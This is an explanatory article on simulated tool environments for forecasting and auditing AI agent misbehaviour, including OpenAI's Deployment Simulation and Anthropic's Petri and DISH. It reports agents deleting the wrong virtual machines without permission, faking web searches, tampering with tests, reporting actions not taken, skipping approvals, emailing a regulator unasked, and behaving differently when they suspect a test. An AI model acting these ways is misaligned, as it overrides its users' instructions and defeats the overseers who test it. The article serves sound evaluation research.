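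The simulator also stores the records that simulated tools create. If create_order returns an order number, a later simulated get_order can find it, and a request for an order that no tool created gets a "not found" error. This is sensible when all the related tools are simulated. In a hybrid test, however, cancel_booking might fail to find QX4T7M, because the booking exists in the airline's database but no simulated tool created it. ADK lets the tester supply a database snapshot or records of earlier runs, which should reduce this risk.

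With a snapshot of the real data, the tester can simulate the lookups too. The lookups and the cancellation would then share a record, which removes the cause of the conflict. The drawbacks are that a language model writes every response and the snapshot gradually goes out of date.

Prepared responses are a simpler fix for a single known case. The tester could make get_customer("C-118") always return a list with Oslo cancelled. But the response depends only on the call's arguments, not on earlier calls, so an agent that looked up the customer before cancelling would find the booking already cancelled. Prepared responses are better suited to simulating faults. A tester can make a payment tool return "Payment declined", delay a response by up to 120 seconds, or make 30% of calls fail, with a fixed random seed so that the failures repeat exactly.

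Other developers use "hybrid" differently. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a system for training agents that operate mobile phones, chooses an environment for each task, not for each tool. Tasks with well-defined, repeatable changes mostly run in coded sandboxes, a language model simulates unusual services that have no suitable code, and real devices handle tasks that depend on live behaviour. As long as a task stays in one environment, its lookups and changes use the same backend state, so this design avoids the conflict in the booking session. However, the agent gets no real data in simulated tasks, and the tester has to accept real changes in tasks that run on devices.

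## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: a simulator that can consult real systems

In the booking session, the agent received a real record that did not reflect the simulated cancellation. OpenAI has tested a design that could avoid this, in which a simulator answers the agent's tool calls but can check real systems first. The design is part of Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave once people use it.

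### Forecasts from past conversations

The method starts with real conversations between users and an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A language model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's output, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain one kind of misbehaviour, the team forecasts the same rate after release. It later grades real conversations with the released model in the same way and compares the two rates.

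The main test used ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For nine of these, all involving disallowed content such as hate or extremism, the team could compare its forecasts with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the existing test in 7. The four GPT-5.4 cases, all of which the simulation got right, are the most convincing, because the team fixed those forecasts before looking at the outcomes (though after the release) and made the others in retrospect.

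Forecasts of the exact rate were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The method also can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

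### Two sources of forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation generates replies or runs tools differently from the real product. It can also be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and had GPT-5.4 answer the same messages again in the simulation. This gives three rates for each fault:

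- A is the forecast, with GPT-5.4 answering messages from GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation.
- B is the rerun, with GPT-5.4 answering messages from its own conversations in the simulation.
- C is the real rate for GPT-5.4 in use.

A and B differ only in the conversations, and B and C differ only in the environment. The total error is the product of the two parts:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The parts can cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment is realistic.

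The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a large improvement, but the behavior became about three times as common.

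Most of this error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, B would equal C, and the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations therefore accounts for at most that much of the calculator-hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8 (20.7 ÷ 2.5).

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating replies with a different pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since corrected. An unrealistic browser may therefore not be the main cause, even though this fault requires a browser. The case is good evidence that a test environment can badly distort a result, but weak evidence against simulated tools in particular.

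OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, repeats the check with GPT-5.5. The median environment error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

Testers of other agents could use the same comparison. For example, an airline whose agent already serves customers could rerun last month's conversations with simulated tools, then compare how often the agent wrongly promises a refund in the reruns and the originals. This would measure how much the test environment changes the result, which comparing individual tool responses can't do.

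### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Reruns are much harder when the model is an agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and many of them read or alter things outside the conversation. Recreating those things exactly is often infeasible, and letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

This kind of harm has happened at OpenAI. An employee gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost.

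For their coding study, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled about 120,000 past Codex runs by OpenAI employees from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in these runs. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redid the last turn of each run, meaning everything the agent did in response to the user's final message. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the results of GPT-5.5's tool calls, using four aids.

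Among other aids, the simulator had a record of the original run, including the real responses GPT-5.4 had received. If GPT-5.5 made the same call, the simulator could return the same response, and if the call was similar, it could adapt the earlier response. The record also shows when a service failed. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. MirrorAPI's developers, by contrast, removed such failures from their training data.

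The simulator also had a copy of the repository (the project's code and files) as it stood at the time, including files not yet added to version control. The copy was in a container, a type of sandbox. When a command needed nothing from outside the container, the simulator could run it there and return the actual output, so part of the "simulated" environment was ordinary software running on a disposable copy.

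For other calls, the simulator could search a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations. These examples show what a tool's responses usually look like, but not what the current call should return.

Finally, the simulator had read-only connectors, which are links to outside services. It could use them to find out what a network call would probably have returned, but not to change anything.

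### How much the connectors helped

To measure realism, the team gave a GPT-5.4 judge the conversation so far and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. Without the aids, the simulated version had a realism win rate of 11.6%. With all four aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Williams and colleagues also tested aids separately. Each one appeared to raise the win rate, and the benefits appeared to add up. But they describe these results only in general terms and give no separate figure for the connectors.

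OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 comes closest to giving a separate figure. It describes a simulator that had the original run and the repository, and doesn't mention connectors or a database. The judge picked the real run 52.5% of the time. OpenAI later repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reported the latter test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Simulator's aids | Judge | Realism win rate |
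|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5, system card | Original run and repository | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system card | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, system card | Rebuilt workspace; others not specified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

The second and third rows suggest that the connectors and the database together added only two points, but the comparison is not controlled. Williams and colleagues revised the prompts for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and the two tests may have used different versions. Still, the original run and the repository seem to account for most of the improvement. That makes sense, because the original run already contains the results of GPT-5.4's real lookups, and GPT-5.5 probably needed many of the same ones.

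The connectors may still matter. Their main benefit should be that the simulator can give true responses where it would otherwise have to invent something, and the judge usually cannot tell a true response from a plausible invention. Measuring the connectors' value would require comparing the simulator's responses, with and without the connectors, to those of the real services.

### How this differs from the hybrid setup

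Both designs combine real data with simulated changes. But in OpenAI's coding study, only the simulator can query the real service, and the agent reads whatever the simulator writes.

| | Hybrid setup | OpenAI's coding study |
|---|---|---|
| What answers a lookup | The real tool | The simulator, which may check a real service |
| What answers a change | The simulator | The simulator, using the container where it can |
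| Can the agent reach live systems? | Yes, through lookups | No |
| Can a lookup reflect a simulated change? | Not without a repair | Yes, if the simulator gets it right |
| Can a model introduce errors into a lookup? | No | Yes |

Keeping the agent away from live systems makes it less likely that private text will leak through a real web search, because the simulator can answer without passing on the agent's exact words. But the simulator is also a language model and might copy the private text into its own query, so restricting the connectors is more reliable than relying on the simulator's judgment.

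The design also makes it less important to sort tools into read-only and state-changing ones. If the connectors really are read-only, a mislabelled tool can't cancel a real booking. The tester has to check the permissions of a few connectors instead of trusting the label on every tool.

The drawback is that real lookups are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The simulator can misread a real response, or skip the connector and invent an answer. Williams and colleagues don't report how often it used the connectors available to it.

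### Lookups after a simulated change

In the booking session, OpenAI's design would send the lookup after the cancellation to the simulator. A connector would give the simulator the real record, with Oslo and Porto both confirmed. The simulator would also have the session so far, including its own message that Oslo was cancelled. It could therefore return the record with only Porto confirmed, leaving the agent no contradiction to explain.

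This design's clearest advantage over a ledger of changes is in handling searches. If the cancellation frees the last seat on the Oslo flight, a simulator with a connector can look up the flight by its number and add it to the search results in the right place. If a change removes a result from a list of ten, the simulator can fetch the eleventh.

The simulator can also correct aggregates such as totals and maximums, but this takes more work. If the agent cancels the most expensive booking, for example, the simulator has to find the next most expensive one to correct the maximum price. It can do so if the service offers a suitable query, but it first has to recognise that the cancellation affects the maximum. A language model could easily miss this, since omitted side effects were among the most common mistakes in EnvSimBench.

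Conflicts should be rare within the container. If the agent edits a file and then runs the project's tests, both commands can work on the same copy of the code, as long as the container keeps its changes between calls. Changes to outside services, such as closing a support ticket, are harder to handle because the simulator has no copy of those services to alter.

Rerunning past conversations also creates the opposite conflict. Suppose GPT-5.4 really closed a ticket during the original run. When GPT-5.5 redoes the turn weeks later, a connector that reads current data will show the ticket as already closed. GPT-5.5 could then conclude that there was nothing to do, although the ticket was open when the user asked. The repository doesn't have this problem because it dates from the time of the conversation. The connectors would need a snapshot from the same time, or the simulator would have to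 work out from the original run which changes to undo.

OpenAI's design therefore gives the simulator the information it needs to avoid many conflicts, but relies on a language model to use it correctly. Williams and colleagues don't report how often their simulator's lookups agreed with its earlier changes. A tester could measure this by making a series of simulated changes, looking up each altered record and counting the contradictions.

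### What a win rate near 50% leaves unproved

To interpret the win rates, suppose the judge recognises a share d of the simulated runs with certainty and guesses on the rest. The simulated run then wins (1 − d)/2 of the comparisons. A win rate of 11.6% means the judge recognises about 77% of the simulated runs, and 49.5% means it recognises about 1%. The later rates of 42% and 42.6% correspond to roughly 15%, although both the agent and the judge had changed by then.

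Even if d were zero, the tool responses could be wrong. A judge without access to the real service can't tell that a project is running 14 virtual machines when the simulator reports 12. The same problem affected the revisions to the simulator's prompt, because the team made them to raise the win rate, and a convincing answer raises it whether or not the answer is correct.

Many such errors are harmless in a forecast of misbehaviour. If an agent tries to delete data without permission, the grader can flag the attempt whatever the tool returns. But the tool's response can also determine whether an agent misbehaves. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the wrong virtual machines only when it failed to find the right ones. A simulator that followed Gecko's rule of inventing missing records would have supplied the three machines the agent was looking for, and the agent might not have misbehaved. An invented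 "access denied" could instead lead an agent to try to get round a restriction that doesn't exist.

These errors are most likely where the new agent departs from the old one's path. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful there, but this is also where new kinds of misbehaviour would appear. If GPT-5.5 searches for passwords in a place GPT-5.4 never looked, the original run can't show what it would find. If that place is part of the project's files, the container will have its contents. Otherwise, the simulator has to rely on its connectors or guess.

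OpenAI has stronger evidence than the win rate that the simulation predicts behaviour. The team had GPT-5.4 redo its own Codex turns with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs. OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars". This is the B and C comparison from the ChatGPT study, applied to an agent. It is the easiest case for the simulator, because GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its own calls, and the simulator can take the results of those from the original run. The comparison also uses overall rates, so opposite errors can cancel out.

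OpenAI later used the simulation to predict that a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would commit serious misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored employees' real use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two models inside one company.

Comparing two models in the same simulator should cancel some of the simulator's errors. OpenAI reran the same 54,218 Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about half of Sol's 73. If the simulated tools doubled both models' rates of misbehaviour, this ratio would stay the same.

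The errors don't cancel if one model reacts to the simulation differently from the other. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models wrote down is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

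### Who could copy the method

The method depends on data that few testers have. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that only AI developers have the private conversations that make the forecasts most accurate. The coding study also needed the files as they stood at the time of each run, a large store of real tool responses, and permission to read the company's internal services. Even OpenAI could use only the runs for which it had the full state of the code, and these may differ from the rest.

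For ordinary chat, outsiders can partly substitute public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, more often than chance. They warn that this result may not carry over to agents. A public chat log doesn't include a repository to restore or provide access to the user's accounts, so a simulator would have to invent nearly everything an agent looked up.

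A company that runs its own agent is in a much better position than an outside auditor. An airline, for example, has its agent's past conversations, every tool response the agent received, and the booking database. It could give a simulator read-only access to that database, or better, to a snapshot from the day of each conversation, and rerun last month's conversations with a new model. It would need customers' consent or another legal basis for using their conversations, and would have to remove personal details without breaking the links between records. An airline that has never deployed an agent has the database but no conversations to rerun, so someone would have to write them first.

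## Petri: simulated tool results and models that notice the test

A tester with no past conversations to rerun can have a language model invent conversations instead. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source toolkit that does this. It tests models for misconduct such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

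### How an audit works

A Petri audit involves three models: an auditor, a target (the model being tested) and a judge. The auditor receives a short instruction, for example to find out whether a coding assistant will tamper with the script that shuts it down. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the target reads first), makes up a set of tools and plays the user. Whenever the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then reads the transcript and scores the target for various kinds of misconduct.

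All the tools in this setup are simulated, so no real lookup can contradict a simulated change, as one did in the booking session. But the auditor has no stored backend state either, so it has to keep track of every file and record it has made up while also working out how to tempt the target. Repeated audits of the same scenario can therefore involve quite different projects and files.

### Two ways a wrong result can distort the score

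Suppose the auditor lists three files in a software project and later shows code that depends on a fourth. The target may conclude that someone deleted the fourth file and recreate it without asking, and the judge may then mark it down for overstepping. Or it may conclude that the project is fake and adjust its behavior to please an examiner. The first reaction makes the target look worse than it is and the second probably makes it look better, so a tester who knows that the tool results contain errors still can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

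The second reaction starts with evaluation awareness, which odd tool results can cause. In three of 80 Petri audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model clearly said it suspected a test, each time because something about the data looked wrong. In one of the three, it concluded that something was intercepting its calls and returning a fake failure.

Noticing a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, has examples in both directions. In one audit, Mythos 5 saw a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner waiting to be dispensed. In its reasoning, it called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the test. Fable 5, running a simulated vending-machine business, reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers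 were only part of the simulation.

To measure how awareness of being tested affects behavior, Anthropic weakened patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity that are linked to that awareness. In 200 scenarios chosen because they often made models suspicious, one of three interventions clearly reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Misconduct also rose modestly, especially the acceptance of claims of authority that the model couldn't verify. The model often noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because some control interventions, based on unrelated sentences about things like trains, changed the misconduct score by similar amounts. Anthropic also reports only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentions being tested much more often than its predecessors.

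Better tools can remove only some of the causes of suspicion. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguished suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) counts inconsistent tool responses and implausible users as environmental cues, which testers can generally avoid. Task cues include unusual authority or contradictory goals, and many scenarios can't tempt the target without them. A user's request that a purchasing assistant buy weapons-grade nuclear material would look unusual even if the tool results were accurate.

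### Measuring whether a model notices

The simplest measure of awareness is how often the target mentions a test in its reasoning or replies, but this misses any suspicion it does not state. The realism win rate comes from asking a model which of two transcripts is real. A model may spot a test when told to look for one even if it did not think of it during the task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* therefore treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to pick out a test as closer to an upper bound.

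A test that prompts no suspicious remarks from a model may still be easy for it to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on simulated AI safety research, using new methods to make the setting realistic. According to Anthropic, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test in one evaluation. It did so 1.3% of the time in another, which started partway through a session in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging the research. Yet when it compared real sessions with synthetic copies, it identified the real one 84% of the time, giving the copies a win rate of 16%. Claude Opus 4.7 was right only 60% of the time. The Institute's new methods had barely reduced the models' ability to tell real sessions from copies.

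Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. All these measures rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but they were only weakly correlated with each other. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy.

### Giving the auditor real material

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether Petri's audits are more convincing when the auditor can copy or adapt real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from a library. The auditor still supplied the tool results itself.

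The audits looked for reward hacking, which here mostly meant tampering with a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, the user asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contained a condition no fix could satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge of realism. The team ran 50 audits for each setup and compared every transcript with 25 real sessions in which Kissane used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

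The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The share of audits that the judge recognised, calculated as for OpenAI's simulator, fell from about 91% to 34%. A smaller library without the codebases also helped substantially.

But the result doesn't show that the simulated tools became more accurate. In a separate set of reward-hacking audits, which started from a more general instruction, the team examined the judge's reasons for spotting the test. With the library, the judge cited "too clean" transcripts much less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think inconsistencies increased because the more complicated environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of. The audits looked more realistic overall, even though this kind of drift may have become a little worse.

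The library also helped much less when the task was suspicious. In a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero with the library. The real transcripts in this comparison were a mixture of coding sessions and chats. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. On three ordinary programming tasks, the library consistently made the audits more realistic.

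### Why the hacking rate may have stayed the same

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. One explanation is that the model hacks tests whether or not it thinks someone is watching. If so, the results of the earlier, less realistic audits were roughly right for this kind of misconduct.

The experiment can't establish this, however, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 50 audits in each setup, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points if the hacking rate were around one half, and about 12 points if it were around 10%.

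The scenarios may also have hidden an effect of realism on how often the target hacked. They included instructions for the auditor to try different wordings if the target behaved well, and to stop once the target had hacked a test. If a more realistic environment made the target more likely to hack on the first attempt, the auditor might still have got it to hack in the less realistic environment after several attempts, and the final rates would then be similar.

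Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is being tested, or that it isn't. A win rate of 32.8% is still well below 50%, so the audits may not have been realistic enough to make a difference. The results could also vary between models. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, hacking rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

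### How fragile the win rate is

The win rate depends on which transcript the judge reads first. In comparisons of ten Petri transcripts with ten real chats, Sonnet 4.5 as judge picked the Petri transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it read that transcript second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 once described the same transcript as a carefully constructed test when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

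An effect of 30 points is larger than the gain from Kissane and colleagues' library. The gain may still be real, because the bias should affect audits with and without the library alike, as long as the order was chosen in the same way for both. But the bias makes the exact level of 32.8% hard to interpret. Testers can correct for it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

The same judges also rated transcripts one at a time for realism, and every Petri transcript scored lower than every real one. Based on those ratings, the judges should never pick a Petri transcript over a real one. But when they compared transcripts in pairs, Sonnet 4.5 picked the Petri transcript 28% to 45% of the time and Opus 4.5 picked it 4% to 7% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. Judges can therefore seem unsure about a transcript in a pair even when they consistently rate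 it as less realistic on its own.

Individual ratings have problems too. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements hard to detect. In their study, the win rate, the individual ratings and the target's own remarks about being tested all indicated that the library had made the audits more realistic, though the size of the improvement is less well supported.

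The score also depends on which real transcripts an audit is compared with. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick chats with harmful requests as the tests. A realistic audit of a harmful request could therefore score well below 50% because of its subject alone. Comparing an audit only with routine coding work makes this worse, since the judge can choose the more dramatic transcript as the test.

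The choice of judge can change the result completely. In a small trial of shutdown and scheming scenarios, the auditor had a library like Kissane and colleagues', and the Petri transcript always came second, the position that favours it. Opus 4.5, as judge, still identified the Petri transcript in all 50 comparisons. Win rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, including OpenAI's result of nearly 50%, for which the judge compared two endings of the same conversation.

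### A real coding program with simulated results

Kissane and colleagues' auditor had to assemble a coding environment from real parts. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) runs the target inside an actual coding program, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The program supplies its own system prompt and tool definitions, so the auditor no longer writes them. DISH is available as Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*.

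When the target calls a tool that reads a file or runs a command, Petri Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the result. Planning and bookkeeping tools run for real. Unlike the hybrid setup, Petri Dish doesn't separate lookups from changes. The auditor writes both results when the target edits a file and then reads it, while adding an item to a to-do list and then reading the list both use the coding program's own data.

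Dividing tools by the data they use, as Petri Dish roughly does, should prevent most read-after-write conflicts. But the target's lookups then return no real data about the project, so the auditor can still lose track of what it has invented.

The coding program can also accidentally reveal that the tool results are invented. It adds notes about its surroundings to the conversation, and these might describe the nearly empty sandbox where it runs when the target should be seeing a large software project. Petri Dish lets the auditor rewrite these notes before the target reads them. This is similar to applying a ledger of changes to real responses, except that the auditor does the rewriting and could make a mistake.

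### How much DISH helped

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. It also introduced critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the target explains what makes each draft look like a test, the auditor revises the drafts, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts and revised each one twice.

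The table shows the realism win rates. The second experiment used 149 scenarios of many kinds, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Target | Coding scenarios: plain Petri → DISH | Varied scenarios: plain Petri → critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% → 21% | 10% → 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% → 2% | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 3% | 2% → 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% → 3% | 1% → 6% |
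| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% → 3% | 14% → 23% |

DISH raised the win rate for all five targets, but only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The rate remained very low for most targets, meaning the judge almost always recognised the test. In the coding scenarios, combining the two techniques gave the highest rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

The targets mentioned being tested about as often with DISH as without it. Scores for concerning behaviour, which run from 0 to 1, rose slightly for most targets and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score changed the most, from 0.31 to 0.41. A real system prompt and real tool definitions evidently don't stop a model from saying it suspects a test if the task and the tool results remain artificial.

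Adding critique refinement to DISH did reduce such remarks. Opus 4.7's awareness score fell from 0.31 to 0.01, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the remarks. The drop is important evidence because the win rates for critique refinement are partly circular. A copy of the target chooses the most realistic draft and another copy judges the finished transcript, so some of the gain may come from fitting what that model rates as realistic.

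A further experiment removed the difference between dramatic tests and routine work by starting each audit with the first message of one of 50 real Claude Code sessions. The team then compared each audit with the original session. Neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them brought no further benefit in this experiment. DISH uses the system prompt and tools of a real coding program, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from the user messages and tool results that the auditor writes.

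### Real tools in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic's internal version of these audits can go further than DISH by letting the tools run. The auditor can connect the target to an isolated computer, where the target uses a Linux desktop or works through Claude Code. Some audits also include copies of Anthropic's codebases or begin partway through a real employee's session. For the audits of Mythos 5, Anthropic compared evaluation awareness in three groups.

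| Group | Scenario | Tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Based on real sessions | Continues or reconstructs an employee's coding session | Vary with the audit |
| Invented coding scenarios | Made up by the auditor | From real tools |
| Fully simulated | Made up by the auditor, on any subject | Written by the auditor |

In audits based on real sessions, Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested. On one measure of its internal activity, its awareness was about the same as in employees' actual coding sessions, but it was markedly higher on another internal measure and when Anthropic asked the model directly.

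This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from real tools, because the audits based on real sessions also had more believable tasks and a real history. The fully simulated group covered subjects far from coding, which by itself makes it easier to tell apart from coding sessions. A direct test would run the same scenarios twice, once with real tools on the isolated computer and once with the auditor writing the results. The comparison also measured only awareness, not whether real tools changed how the model behaved.

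Real tools make the auditor's job easier. Anthropic says the public version of Petri has no real tools or transcripts to work from, which makes realistic simulation especially difficult. The isolated computer is a disposable copy, like the one considered for the booking session, so it suits coding projects better than tasks that depend on an outside company's systems.

### When more realism changes the test

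If models behave better when they notice they are being tested, more realistic audits should find more misconduct. The evidence is mixed, partly because making an audit more realistic also changes what happens in it.

Anthropic's Petri 2.0 added more believable scenarios and a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together these reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Misconduct stayed at about the same level for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for misconduct now came later, in the middle of routine material, and some models missed them. A lower score in such an audit may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

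*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that critique refinement raised the rate of concerning behaviour for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.5. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blatant for every target.

Sonnet 4.6 usually refused openly harmful requests in the plain audits. In the realistic audits, the harmful request was often part of routine work and came from someone with plausible authority. Sonnet 4.6 then tended to go along with it, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 was more likely in the realistic audits to agree with a sympathetic user who objected to its assessment. In long tasks, it also reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped approval steps, some of which appeared only in the more realistic system prompt.

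GPT-5.5 scored high in the plain audits largely because it took drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found written evidence of wrongdoing, someone had bluntly ordered it to stop, and it had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never produced this combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. It had also been the model most willing to follow blunt harmful requests. The realistic audits replaced these with subtler ones, and GPT-5.5 was less susceptible to those than Sonnet 4.6 was.

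GPT-5.5's score might have fallen partly because its feedback often steered the auditor away from the original instructions, so that some audits left their intended subject. But its score also fell in the audits that stayed on the subject. The same paper cites a similar result for Gemini agents from Gram, another automated auditing system, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misconduct reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.
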